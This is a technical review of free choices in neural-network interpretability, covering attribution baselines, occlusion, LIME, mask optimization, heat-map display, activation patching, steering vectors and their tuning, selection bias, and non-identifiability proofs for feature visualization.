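A black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 wherever the input equals the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a network that correctly predicts high risk for a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0 for that prediction.

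Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. For object recognition, a black image meets both conditions. They acknowledge that random noise does too, but say black may give cleaner pictures of edges. That preference is reasonable for display, but it means choosing a baseline by how the result looks.

With a mean baseline, the problem is instead that inputs close to the mean tend to get little credit, because (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is small. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found this in the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solution circles two lobes. All three variables got little credit near the centre. The paper regards an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question explicit, but warns that a mean state may never occur.

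A researcher can average the scores over many baselines instead of relying on one. When the baselines come from the training data, this is called expected gradients. In the small example, averaging equally over (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0.25 and x₂ a score of 0.75. Different weights would give different scores, so the researcher has to choose a distribution of baselines instead of a single one.

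Sturmfels and colleagues also compared baselines on 1,000 images by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how quickly the network's output fell. Training examples and uniform noise did well as baselines, as did the blurred image, particularly when the test also blurred the pixels. They did not name a best baseline. Such scores can depend heavily on the choice. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), integrated gradients scored almost twice as high with a blurred baseline as with a zero baseline.

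Choosing the baseline that best highlights the object is unreliable, because the network may be relying on something else. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits in which the top left corner encoded the correct answer. Expected gradients correctly showed that the network relied on the corner. A simple edge detector, which did not use the network, traced the digits and produced a more sensible-looking map.

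### Recent proposals for choosing a baseline

One approach is to check that the baseline is neutral. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of 14 networks that detect patterns in molecules, justifies a zero baseline by noting that every network predicts "no pattern" there. This check rules out some bad baselines but can leave many candidates. In the small example, f is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0), so both baselines pass the check, but they give x₁ different scores.

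Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the all-zero input on more general grounds. They argue that people implicitly describe an image by comparing it with a black one, and that both people and networks interpret images through pixel values, which start at 0. But they show that an object detector still outputs boxes and category scores for a black image, so black is not neutral for every network. They accept those outputs as the reference point. "Zero" can also be ambiguous because many image networks first subtract an average colour from every pixel, and an all-zero input after that step is a mid-toned image rather than a black one.

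*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes the baseline from the opposite category. To explain why a classifier found a tumour in a tissue slide, it samples patches from slides without tumours. The paper rejects a zero baseline because zero may have an unintended meaning in the network's internal representation, and the dataset mean because it often favours the more common category. The resulting scores show what distinguishes the slide from one without a tumour rather than from a blank one, and this is probably close to what a pathologist wants to know.

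For classifiers with two categories, *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends a baseline on the decision boundary, where the network gives each category a probability of 0.5. The baseline should also resemble the training data and be the boundary point closest to the input. Each search starts at the input and repeatedly moves towards a random example of whichever category currently has the lower probability, in steps that shrink as the probability approaches 0.5. After many searches, the researcher picks the boundary point nearest to the input.

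If x₁x₂ is the probability of one category, the nearest boundary point to (1, 1) is about (0.71, 0.71). Each feature then gets 0.25, because the scores add up to only the rise in probability from 0.5 to 1. Using the nearest boundary point also gives each input its own baseline, so scores for different inputs are not directly comparable.

Morasso and colleagues tested the rule only on synthetic data. They regard positive scores as a benefit because a researcher can then interpret the signs instead of discarding them. But at the nearest boundary point, the gradient is parallel to the direction toward the input, which makes each feature's contribution there zero or positive. Positive scores are therefore partly a consequence of the rule, and weak evidence that it gives the right baseline.

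*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) does not use a chosen baseline image. It defines absence of information as a prediction that gives every category the same probability. Starting from the original image, the program changes the pixels in small steps to move the prediction towards this uniform one by the shortest route under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. It adds up the gradients along the way.

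The FRInGe paper compares its method with ten others on six image classifiers. One measure is based on whether the network's confidence returns in proportion to the pixels' scores as they are restored in order of score. FRInGe had the highest average on this measure for five of the six networks. On standard tests that depend only on the order of the pixels, a method that gradually sharpens a blurred image did better than FRInGe.

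FRInGe removes one free choice but adds others. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned six settings separately for each network, using some of the images on which they later evaluated the method. For example, the limit on how far the image could move in one step was 0.61 for one network and 24.18 for another. This limit and the strength of a smoothness penalty affected the tuning score most. The search for an image with a uniform prediction can also stop before finding one, in which case the scores explain the difference from the image where it stopped. FRInGe took 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

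A simpler option is to report several baselines. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of networks that detect depression from brain recordings, used both a zero baseline and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The zero baseline represents no signal, while the noise removes the signal's patterns over time. Reporting both lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the baseline, though it doesn't settle which baseline is right.

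### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion covers part of the input, often with a grey patch, and measures how much the output falls. The researcher chooses the size of the patch, how far to move it each time, and what to fill it with. For f = x₁x₂, replacing either feature with 0 removes the whole output, so each gets a score of 1, whereas integrated gradients gave each 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two methods is informative about a network only to the extent that the methods share settings such as the baseline and path.

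Patch size matters most when features can substitute for each other. If the output is the larger of two equal inputs, x₁ and x₂, covering either one changes nothing, but covering both removes the output. If a network can recognize a dog from either ear, a patch over one ear may have no effect, while a patch large enough to cover both may have a large effect.

LIME hides many random combinations of features and fits a linear model to the outputs. For images, the features are usually superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. In the small example, let zᵢ be 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME then chooses b, w₁ and w₂ to minimize

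Σ π(z) (f(z) − b − w₁z₁ − w₂z₂)²,

where π(z) gives more weight to combinations that resemble the original input. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the scores. Full versions usually add a penalty for complexity.

If π weights all four combinations equally, both scores are 0.5. If it gives almost no weight to the combination with both features hidden, the scores approach 1. The researcher chooses how quickly π falls with distance from the input, and can therefore get the answer of either integrated gradients or occlusion.

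The random seed also affects the result, because it determines which combinations are sampled. Suppose the sample misses the combination in which only x₂ is visible, and the other three count equally. The linear model then fits them perfectly with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. A slightly larger sample solves this with two features, but 50 superpixels have about 10¹⁵ combinations, so a real analysis always uses a tiny fraction of them. Repeating the run with new seeds does not reveal how the choice of superpixels affects the result, for example when one superpixel merges a dog's collar with its neck.

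### Optimized masks

Occlusion tests patches that the researcher has fixed in advance. Meaningful Perturbation, a method by Fong and Vedaldi, searches for the best region to remove. Each pixel has a mask value mᵢ, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it completely, often with a blurred copy. The program minimizes

f(x after masking) + λ Σ mᵢ + μ TV(m),

where λ penalizes large masks and μ penalizes ragged ones through total variation.

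For f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of 0, and without the smoothness term, the objective becomes (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + λ(m₁ + m₂). The best mask removes nothing if λ is above 1 and exactly one feature if λ is below 1. Removing either feature gives the same objective value.

The starting mask then determines which explanation the search returns. With λ = 0.5 and small steps, a start that hides slightly more of x₁ than of x₂ ends with only x₁ removed, so only x₁ looks important. If the start hides slightly more of x₂, only x₂ looks important. If both features start equally hidden, the search stalls with each feature half removed, although this is not the best solution. A researcher who runs the search once sees only one of these three explanations.

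The researcher also chooses the blur radius and the number of iterations. A light blur may leave an object recognizable, so that even a large mask barely lowers the output, while a heavy blur removes more but may produce an image unlike any in the training data. A search that stops early may keep traces of the starting mask. Sarpong and Commey describe a later method, Extremal Perturbations, that replaces the penalty weight λ with a fixed area and finds the best mask of that size. The researcher still has to choose how much of the image to mask, but an area is easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

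### Displaying the scores

Researchers usually turn the scores into a heat map, which involves further choices. A colour image has three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel. Sturmfels and colleagues take the absolute value of their sum, while Martino and Tschiatschek take the largest of their absolute values when they rank pixels. For scores of 3, −3 and 1, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 3.

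Discarding the sign of attribution scores can make maps clearer, as Smilkov and colleagues found for photographs, where an object may be darker or lighter than its background. But it can also hide a finding. When Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades eye disease, the edges of lesions got positive scores and the interiors got negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. Absolute values could have made the whole lesion look important.

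A few pixels often have much higher scores than the rest, which can leave a map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap scores at the 99th percentile. They also discuss multiplying the map by the image, which gives sharper pictures but can copy edges from the image into the map. If black is coded as 0, multiplying also sets the score of every black pixel to 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

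Thresholds can exaggerate small differences. If four regions score 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, a map that shows only scores above 0.255 makes it look as if only one region mattered. Smoothing a map after computing it can merge scattered pixels into what looks like a coherent object. Readers often draw their conclusions from the displayed map, even though these steps change only how the scores are shown.

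### Attribution to internal components

Researchers can apply the same ideas to components inside a network, such as the attention heads that move information between tokens in a language model. Activation patching swaps activations between two runs. To study how a model recalls capital cities, a researcher might use "The capital of France is" as the clean prompt and "The capital of Italy is" as the corrupted prompt. The researcher saves the activations from both runs, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the clean run. If the model is now more likely to output "Paris", that component probably carries information about the country.

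The corrupted prompt determines which components the experiment can find. The answer to both prompts here is a capital, so components that detect this kind of question behave similarly in both runs and show little effect. A corrupted prompt about an unrelated subject would reveal these components, along with many others.

The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose the output is x₁x₂, and both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Putting the clean value of x₁ into the corrupted run gives 1 × 0 = 0, so the output doesn't change and x₁ appears to do nothing. Putting the corrupted value into the clean run gives 0 × 1 = 0, so the output falls from 1 to 0 and x₁ appears essential. The first experiment tests whether x₁ is sufficient, and the second tests whether it is necessary. A report that mentions only "the effect of patching" does not distinguish them.

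A researcher can replace an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts, instead of with a value from another prompt. This ablation value plays the same role as the baseline in integrated gradients and has similar problems. The component may never produce zero, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways.

The researcher also has to choose a metric. One option is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If this difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after patching, the patch has recovered 2 of the 8 points, or 25%. Another option is the probability of "Paris". If these two words are the only possible outputs, that probability is 98.2% on the clean prompt, 1.8% on the corrupted one and 11.9% after patching, so the same patch has recovered only about 10%.

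Researchers can also patch the connections between components, but a language model can have far too many to patch one by one. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a connection that carries the activation e, the estimated change in the metric m is

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂m/∂e,

with the gradient taken on the clean run. This needs one run on each prompt and one gradient calculation. But it assumes that the metric changes in a straight line, so it can fail when an effect has levelled off. If the metric is e up to a maximum of 1, and e falls from 2 to 0, the true change is −1 and the estimate is 0. Averaging gradients at several points between the two activations reduces the error, but the researcher then has to choose a path and a number of steps, as in integrated gradients.

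Finally, the researcher decides which connections belong to the circuit. They can keep the 100 highest-scoring connections, every connection above a threshold, or the smallest set that preserves 90% of the metric. Ranking by signed value instead of absolute value can leave out connections that work against the correct answer. Two researchers with identical scores could therefore publish different circuits. Three ablation values, two patching directions, two metrics and four circuit sizes give 48 specifications, and varying the prompts adds more.

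## Free choices in activation steering

To steer a model by changing an activation h to h + αv, a researcher has to choose example texts, which tokens' activations to read, and how to turn those activations into the vector v. The researcher also has to choose the vector's length, the strength α, the layer where it is added, and when to add it. A person or an automated grader then has to judge whether the output shows the intended behaviour and still makes sense.

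### Contrast examples and token positions

Most steering vectors are built from pairs of texts, one with the target behaviour and one without it. The vector reflects every consistent difference between the two sets of texts. If the polite answers used to build a politeness vector are also longer than the rude ones, the vector will partly encode length.

*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli et al., 2026) compares two ways of building the pairs. The researchers wanted models that answer questions about images to handle ambiguous questions better. If someone asks what the man is holding and the picture shows several men, the model should ask which one, or answer for each. In free-form pairs, the researchers appended a good response to the question in one text and a bad response in the other, so the two texts could differ in length and wording. In multiple-choice pairs, the prompt listed both responses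 as options A and B, and the texts differed only in the final letter. Multiple-choice pairs give a cleaner contrast, but they are less like the open-ended answers that the vector has to change.

The multiple-choice vectors worked more consistently than the free-form ones. However, the researchers had chosen the layers using multiple-choice vectors and reused those layers for the free-form ones, which may have favoured the multiple-choice method. Researchers can also choose the prompt format, and *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found no clear winner among seven prompt types.

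The number of pairs is easier to choose. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed vectors from random subsets of pairs and compared them with a vector from 500 pairs. On most of 36 datasets, 150 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. But adding pairs reduces only random error, so if a vector partly encodes length, more pairs won't fix that.

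Researchers also choose which tokens to take activations from. In multiple-choice pairs, the answer letter is the natural choice. With full responses, many researchers average over all the tokens. If a 50-token email is formal only in its five-token greeting, averaging gives a difference from the informal version that is a tenth as large as the average over the greeting alone. The last token may not show the difference at all.

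### Building the vector

The simplest method uses the mean difference between the two sets of activations. Another uses the first principal component of the differences between pairs, which is the direction in which those differences vary most (*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, 2025). These two directions can be perpendicular. If an activation has two numbers and two pairs have the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean difference is (1, 0), the part the two differences share, while the first principal component is (0, 1), the direction in which they vary. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to decide which way is "more polite".

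A third method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses its weights as the vector. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) did this for honesty and compassion. The classifier's directions closely matched the mean differences at every layer, so the choice between these two methods probably mattered little there.

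The method of computing steering vectors mattered a great deal in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took image generators that others had improved with reinforcement learning and measured how much of the improvement a fixed set of steering vectors could reproduce in the original models. For rendering requested text, mean-difference vectors recovered 21.5% of the improvement, while vectors trained to make the original model's predictions match the improved model's recovered 94.4%. When the researchers removed the component of the trained vectors along the mean difference, the remainder kept 96% of the effect. Someone who tried only mean differences could have concluded that no fixed set of steering vectors explains the improvement.

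For a different goal, matching human preferences, the mean difference pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short. It raised the preference score by 0.95, compared with 1.42 for the trained vectors. When the researchers rescaled it to the length of the trained vectors, it raised the score by 1.23.

Researchers can also build a vector from sparse autoencoder features in more than one way. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts how a steering vector changes each feature. Solving this map for the mathematically optimal vector gave a steering score of 0.07 for London. Using the map's own direction for the London feature, with a correction for side effects, gave 0.54. For anger, the scores were much closer, at 0.19 and 0.24 respectively.

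### Vectors trained by gradient descent

A researcher can also train v directly while the model's weights stay fixed. In the approach that Dunefsky and Cohan introduced in 2025, which can work from a single example, training makes a desired completion y⁺ more likely and an undesired completion y⁻ less likely. Typical losses for a prompt x are

L⁺ = −log P(y⁺ | x, v) and L⁻ = −log(1 − P(y⁻ | x, v)).

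These losses alone do not determine a vector. Suppose v has two components, the probability of the desired completion is 1/(1 + e^(−v₁)), and v₂ has no effect on it. The loss keeps falling as v₁ grows, so there is no best vector. Stopping when the probability reaches 90% gives a v₁ of about 2.2, and stopping at 99% gives about 4.6. A norm constraint, which fixes the vector's length, would remove this dependence on the stopping point, but the researcher would have to choose the length.

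The random seed also matters when it sets the starting vector. Training leaves v₂ at its starting value because the loss doesn't depend on it, so starting at (0, 0) gives v₂ = 0 and starting at (0, 2) gives v₂ = 2. The two resulting vectors work equally well on this prompt but may behave differently on another prompt where v₂ matters. Starting from zero avoids this random variation but doesn't show that the solution is unique. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general proof of this kind of ambiguity under a linear approximation.

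Researchers have used different stopping rules. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) stops training on each completion once its loss falls below a target. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026), a study of speech recognition, trains vectors for 500 steps, starting from zero. It checks them 15 times during training and keeps those with the lowest error on validation data, usually from speakers outside the training set. It also sets each model's learning rate according to the size of its activations, using 0.05 for one model and 0.001 for another.

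Training does not always determine the steering strength either. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) trains a vector until the loss converges, then rescales it at test time. Longer tutor utterances influenced the loss more, so the model tended to talk for too long at the trained strength. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) instead trains the strength α and the direction together. This replaces a search over α with choosing two learning rates and two starting sizes, for which the paper derives rules.

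Very different vectors can have similar effects. The blog post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes training new vectors to reproduce a known vector's effect on later activations, while forcing each one to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, did something similar with vectors that transfer the benefits of reinforcement learning to a language model. On a science benchmark, the first set of vectors gave an accuracy of 67.5%, and the eighth set, orthogonal to the previous seven at every layer, gave 62.0%.

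A researcher who trains one vector that works therefore cannot call it "the" direction for that behaviour. But the result is not arbitrary. When Cai and colleagues varied how they trained the improved model that the vectors imitate, the same procedure gave broadly similar directions in the same order.

### Strength, layer and timing

A steering strength can't be interpreted without knowing the length of the vector it multiplies. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) sometimes scaled their vectors to length 1 before combining them. They then used strengths of 30 and 58 at two layers of one language model, but 4 and 8 at the same layers of another. Herbster and colleagues scale each vector to the average gap between the two classes of activations, so a strength of 1 moves an activation by that gap.

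Normalization makes steering strengths easier to compare but can discard useful information. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), vectors became longer when the prompts used to build them contained worked examples. Rescaling these vectors to their original length made them weaker than a vector built without examples.

Researchers must choose a steering strength high enough to change the model's output but low enough to keep the text coherent. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered a model towards explaining things by analogy. The first version of the vector worked at a strength of 1, but at 2 the model got stuck repeating itself because the vector strongly promoted the word "Imagine". Removing that part of the vector solved the problem in the examples shown. Other papers give less detail about how they chose the strength. *Disentangling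 Steering Vectors* (2026) sets its weak, intermediate and strong levels "based on the overall quality of steered outputs", which is not specific enough for another researcher to reproduce the levels exactly.

The best layer depends on the task and the type of vector. Cai and colleagues found that trained vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output, perhaps because few layers remained to make a fixed shift act differently in different contexts. Herbster and colleagues got the best results around layers 26 to 29 of an 80-layer model. But for one-word factual answers, mean-difference vectors can work only in late layers.

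Researchers also choose whether to add the vector at every token, including those in the prompt, or only at the tokens that the model generates. Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that steer a token only if its activation falls on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The first moves the activation to a fixed target, and the second reflects it across the boundary. These methods generally preserved the model's other abilities better than adding the same vector everywhere. They also change the meaning of α, which sets how far the target lies beyond the average good activation in the first method and the size of the reflection in the second.

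### The judge and the coherence cut-off

Another language model usually scores the steered text. Riedler and colleagues checked their judge model against two human annotators, and it agreed with each of them on about 90% of responses. But an accurate judge can still use too narrow a criterion. This one scored whether a response answered for several possible referents, not whether the answers were true. When a human checked responses to 50 ambiguous questions per model, 26 to 31 responses answered for several referents accurately, and another 9 to 16 did so with factual errors.

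Stronger steering tends to increase the target behaviour but also damage the text, so the researcher has to decide how much damage to accept. Subbiah and colleagues required an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100, and noted that earlier work generally used 50. Herbster and colleagues required 90% of the score the model gets with a well-behaved system prompt and no steering. Riedler and colleagues allowed up to 5% of responses to be highly repetitive.

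Suppose that a vector gives these scores, and that the unsteered model's coherence is 95:

| Strength | Behaviour score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 92 |
| 3 | 70 | 80 |
| 4 | 88 | 60 |

A cut-off of 50 selects strength 4, a cut-off of 75 selects strength 3, and a cut-off of 85.5 (90% of the unsteered score) selects strength 2. The same vector and outputs could therefore give a reported effect of 88, 70 or 55.

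### Two tuning procedures

Subbiah and colleagues tested whether steering can make a model follow 36 writing preferences, such as using a formal tone, emojis or rhymes. For each preference and model, they tried layers 16 and 20 with whole-number strengths from 1 to 5, giving ten settings. They scored each setting on five randomly sampled questions, then kept the setting that expressed the trait most strongly among those with a coherence of at least 75. They then tried strengths up to 0.5 above and below the winner in steps of 0.1, using the same rule. They tested up to 20 distinct settings per preference, stopping early if a setting scored at least 90 for the trait and was coherent enough.

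Subbiah and colleagues first reported results with the same judge and the same kind of question that they had used for tuning, and described these results as the best case. When they switched the task to writing emails and summaries, many traits became much weaker, though a few, such as the style of a tweet, became stronger. They conclude that steering depends heavily on the task. That is plausible, but they also changed the judge, and some of the winning settings may have done well on their five questions by chance. A test on new questions of the original kind would have shown how much of the decline was due to chance.

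Riedler and colleagues limited layer tuning by pooling results across models and datasets. They steered each layer of three models with strengths of 1 and −1, using one dataset for asking clarifying questions and another for answering for each possible referent. They averaged the difference in behaviour across the six combinations of model and dataset, then picked the single layer and the block of five layers with the largest averages, which were layer 21 and layers 20 to 24. Either dataset alone would have led to the same choice. Pooling makes a chance result in one condition less likely to determine the choice of layer, but a model whose best layer lies elsewhere will look less steerable than it is.

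They then tuned the strength separately for each combination of model, dataset, vector type, number of layers and prompt condition. They chose 72 strengths in total, each from a grid of eight values, using 300 development questions per dataset. They picked the value that changed the behaviour most, provided that no more than 5% of responses were highly repetitive. In one case every value failed this rule, so they took the least repetitive one, at 6.3%. A few of the chosen strengths were at the end of the grid, so a larger value might have worked better.

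The final results came from a separate test set of 600 questions per dataset, which is a clear strength of the study. The test set also revealed a problem that tuning could not have detected, because the development questions were all ambiguous. Steering with an added instruction in the prompt produced the target behaviour on 86.4% of ambiguous test questions on average, but also on 66.3% of unambiguous ones, where it was unwanted. The full method, which uses a classifier to decide whether to steer towards or away from the behaviour, lowered these rates to 73.6% and 17.0%.

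The prompt also mattered. One model asked clarifying questions in 3% of ambiguous cases with steering alone, 44% with the instruction alone, and 92% with both. Testing the vector only without the instruction would have made it look almost useless.

### Selection bias in tuning

Picking the best of many settings inflates its score, even if the researcher reports it honestly. Suppose that a researcher tries 20 settings on five questions each, and that every setting truly succeeds half the time. The chance that a given setting succeeds on all five questions is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

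1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

The highest-scoring setting will on average score about 89%, even though all the settings are equally good. In practice, neighbouring strengths often give similar outputs, so the inflation would usually be smaller.

More questions help a lot. With eight equally good settings and 300 questions each, the winner would average only about 54%.

Testing the winner on new questions removes the remaining bias. Its old score is too high because the researcher chose the winner for doing well on the old questions. The new questions played no part in that choice, so its score on them will average its true rate of 50%. This only works if the researcher accepts the result. If they see a disappointing score, change the strength and test again on the same new questions, those questions have become part of the tuning.

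The choice of new questions should also depend on the claim being tested. A researcher can use new questions of the same kind to correct for luck in the original result, or use a different task to test whether the effect transfers. If the researcher only uses new questions from a different task, a lower score could mean that the original result was partly luck or that the effect doesn't transfer.

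### Predicting the right layer

Researchers would need less tuning if they could predict a good layer before steering. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes the Linear Accessibility Profile for this purpose. The profile takes a language model's last step, which scores each possible next token, and applies it to the activations at every earlier layer too, a technique known as the logit lens. It records how often the correct token comes out on top:

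A(ℓ) = share of prompts whose correct token ranks first at layer ℓ.

The researcher then steers at the layer where A is highest. The idea is that a steering vector works best where the model already represents the concept in a form that its output step can use. As diagnostics, the full profile also measures how much better a small trained network can recover the answer from the same activations and how strongly random changes at that layer affect the output.

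Billa tested the rule on five types of question with Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers, using mean-difference vectors. On four of them, the layer it chose had at least 99.7% of the effect of the best layer found by exhaustive search. On the fifth, geography, the rule chose the final layer, which had only 0.1% of the best layer's effect. Billa considers the final layer anomalous, and without it the rule also found the best layer for geography. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had almost no effect on any of the five.

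However, always using the second-to-last layer worked nearly as well as using the profile. It had the same effect on three types of question, 92% of the profile's effect on arithmetic and 79% on geography. The profile clearly beats the middle layer on these tasks, but has only a small advantage over this simple rule. Its success also depends on the choice of lens. With a lens that has a trained correction for each layer, the profile found the best layer only for geography.

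The profile may be more useful for predicting which concepts a researcher can steer at all. Billa first found a correlation of only 0.18 across different types of question, which could easily have been chance. Billa attributed this to differences in format and in the number of possible answers, and built 25 sets of more uniform questions, each set with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. On each of five models, 23 or 24 of the sets were usable, and a set's highest value of A had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect.

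This redesign is reasonable, and Billa reports the earlier result, but Billa chose it after seeing the data. Part of the high correlation also comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with a peak A above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 on two models and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three. The main tests covered only single-token answers, so a researcher who wants to steer honesty or writing style would need a different measure of A.

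## Proofs that different explanations can fit the same output

Two explanations of a network can contradict each other and still fit everything a researcher has measured. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observations allow only one value for it. If it is not identifiable, more observations of the same kind will not determine its value, so the value a researcher reports depends partly on other choices. Several groups have proved non-identifiability results for feature visualization, attribution and steering. They usually construct two functions or vectors that give the same measurement but differ in what the researcher wants to know.

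### What a maximum reveals about a function

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how much the input that activates a unit most can reveal about the unit's response to other inputs. They assumed that the search for the inputs with the highest and lowest activations works perfectly, which makes the task easier than it is in practice. The researcher receives these two inputs and their activation values, and must predict the activation f(x) for a new input x.

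Guessing halfway between the minimum and maximum of f is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other rule guarantees a smaller error if the researcher knows only that f is a neural network and what its extreme inputs and values are. For any prediction rule, some network with the same extreme inputs and values makes the rule wrong by at least half the range at some input.

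The proof uses only two functions of x, a single number between 0 and 1. Both give an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. A researcher who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both functions. At x = 0.5, where the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, that prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The researcher can't tell whether the activation there is closer to its maximum or its minimum. Both functions consist of straight pieces, so a neural network can represent them exactly. Knowing that the activation never falls as x rises would not help, because neither function ever decreases.

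Knowing that f is convex helps only a little. A straight line between two points on a convex function's graph never passes below the graph, which excludes the function that rises early and then stays flat. But f(x) = x and the function that stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then follows 2x − 1 are both convex. They have the same extremes, and at x = 0.5 they give 0.5 and 0. The best guess is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 for both, so the unavoidable error falls from half the range to a quarter.

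If f is a straight line with one input, two points determine it, so prediction is perfect. With two inputs, two points may not determine even a linear function. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 1 and the second equals 0.

These theorems are pessimistic because they measure the error at the worst input and cover every function of a given type, including functions that training may never produce. A researcher may also be able to narrow down the possible functions by knowing what image classifiers tend to detect, but the conclusion then rests partly on that knowledge as well as on the picture. Showing more images doesn't remove the problem, because two simple functions can share their ten highest-activating inputs and still behave very differently on nearby inputs. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that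 someone with access to a network can build a version whose visualizations are unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

### Visualizations and photographs inside GoogLeNet

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified network, GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1. They studied units in the last layer because each one stands for a known category. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate similar units in earlier layers to those the photographs activate. For each of ten randomly chosen categories, they made ten visualizations with the 2017 method and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs from the same category score 1 and two from different categories score 0.

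Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0. Photographs of cats resembled visualizations of cats about as little as they resembled photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers would matter little, since those layers respond to edges and textures, but the similarity stayed low in layers that respond to parts of objects.

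An ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain the low values. The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contained only objects outside the training categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object in these datasets still produced much more similar activations than visualizations and photographs did. However, visualizations may be much further from the training data than either dataset, so their unusualness could still explain the result.

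The experiment is good evidence that these visualizations cause unusual activity in the middle of this network, but weaker evidence that they mislead people about what a unit detects. The correlation gives equal weight to every activation in a layer, so two images could share the few activations that matter for cats and still have a low correlation. The experiment also covered only one visualization method and the last layer of one network. Given this evidence, Geirhos and colleagues reasonably recommend using feature visualization for exploration rather than for confirming a hypothesis.

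They also tested their theory's prediction that units with simpler responses should be easier to interpret. For 84 units, they had data on how well people could use visualizations to tell strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones. They started a search from photographs that activated each unit strongly and measured the angle between successive gradients. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to be easier to interpret (correlation −0.36, p = .001).

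But the correlation weakened when Geirhos and colleagues included all 512 steps. A second measure of simplicity, the distance of the search from a straight line between its start and end, had a correlation of only 0.02. They call the evidence preliminary. Their analysis is also a small example of researcher degrees of freedom, because support for the prediction depended on the measure and the number of steps.

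### Deletion scores and the choice of baseline

Researchers often use a deletion score to decide which attribution method is best, but this score also needs a baseline. To compute it, they replace features with the baseline one at a time, starting with the feature the method scored highest, and add up the network's outputs after each replacement. A low total means the output fell quickly, which suggests that the method found the important features.

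Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied the problem in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. For this model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score each feature by its weight, wᵢ. Occlusion and integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, rank the features by wᵢxᵢ. The two rankings can differ, as they do for the weights (1, 5) and the input (2, 0.2):

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
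|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 5 |
| Weight times input | 2 | 1 |
| Size of change when set to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Size of average change when adding noise that averages 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Setting features to zero makes feature 1 look more important, which agrees with occlusion and integrated gradients, but adding noise makes feature 2 look more important, which agrees with the gradient.

In the proof, the first replacement affects every output in the total, the second affects every output but one, and so on, so the total is lowest when the largest decreases come first. Setting feature i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so ranking by wᵢxᵢ is optimal. For a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1, Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by weight is optimal.

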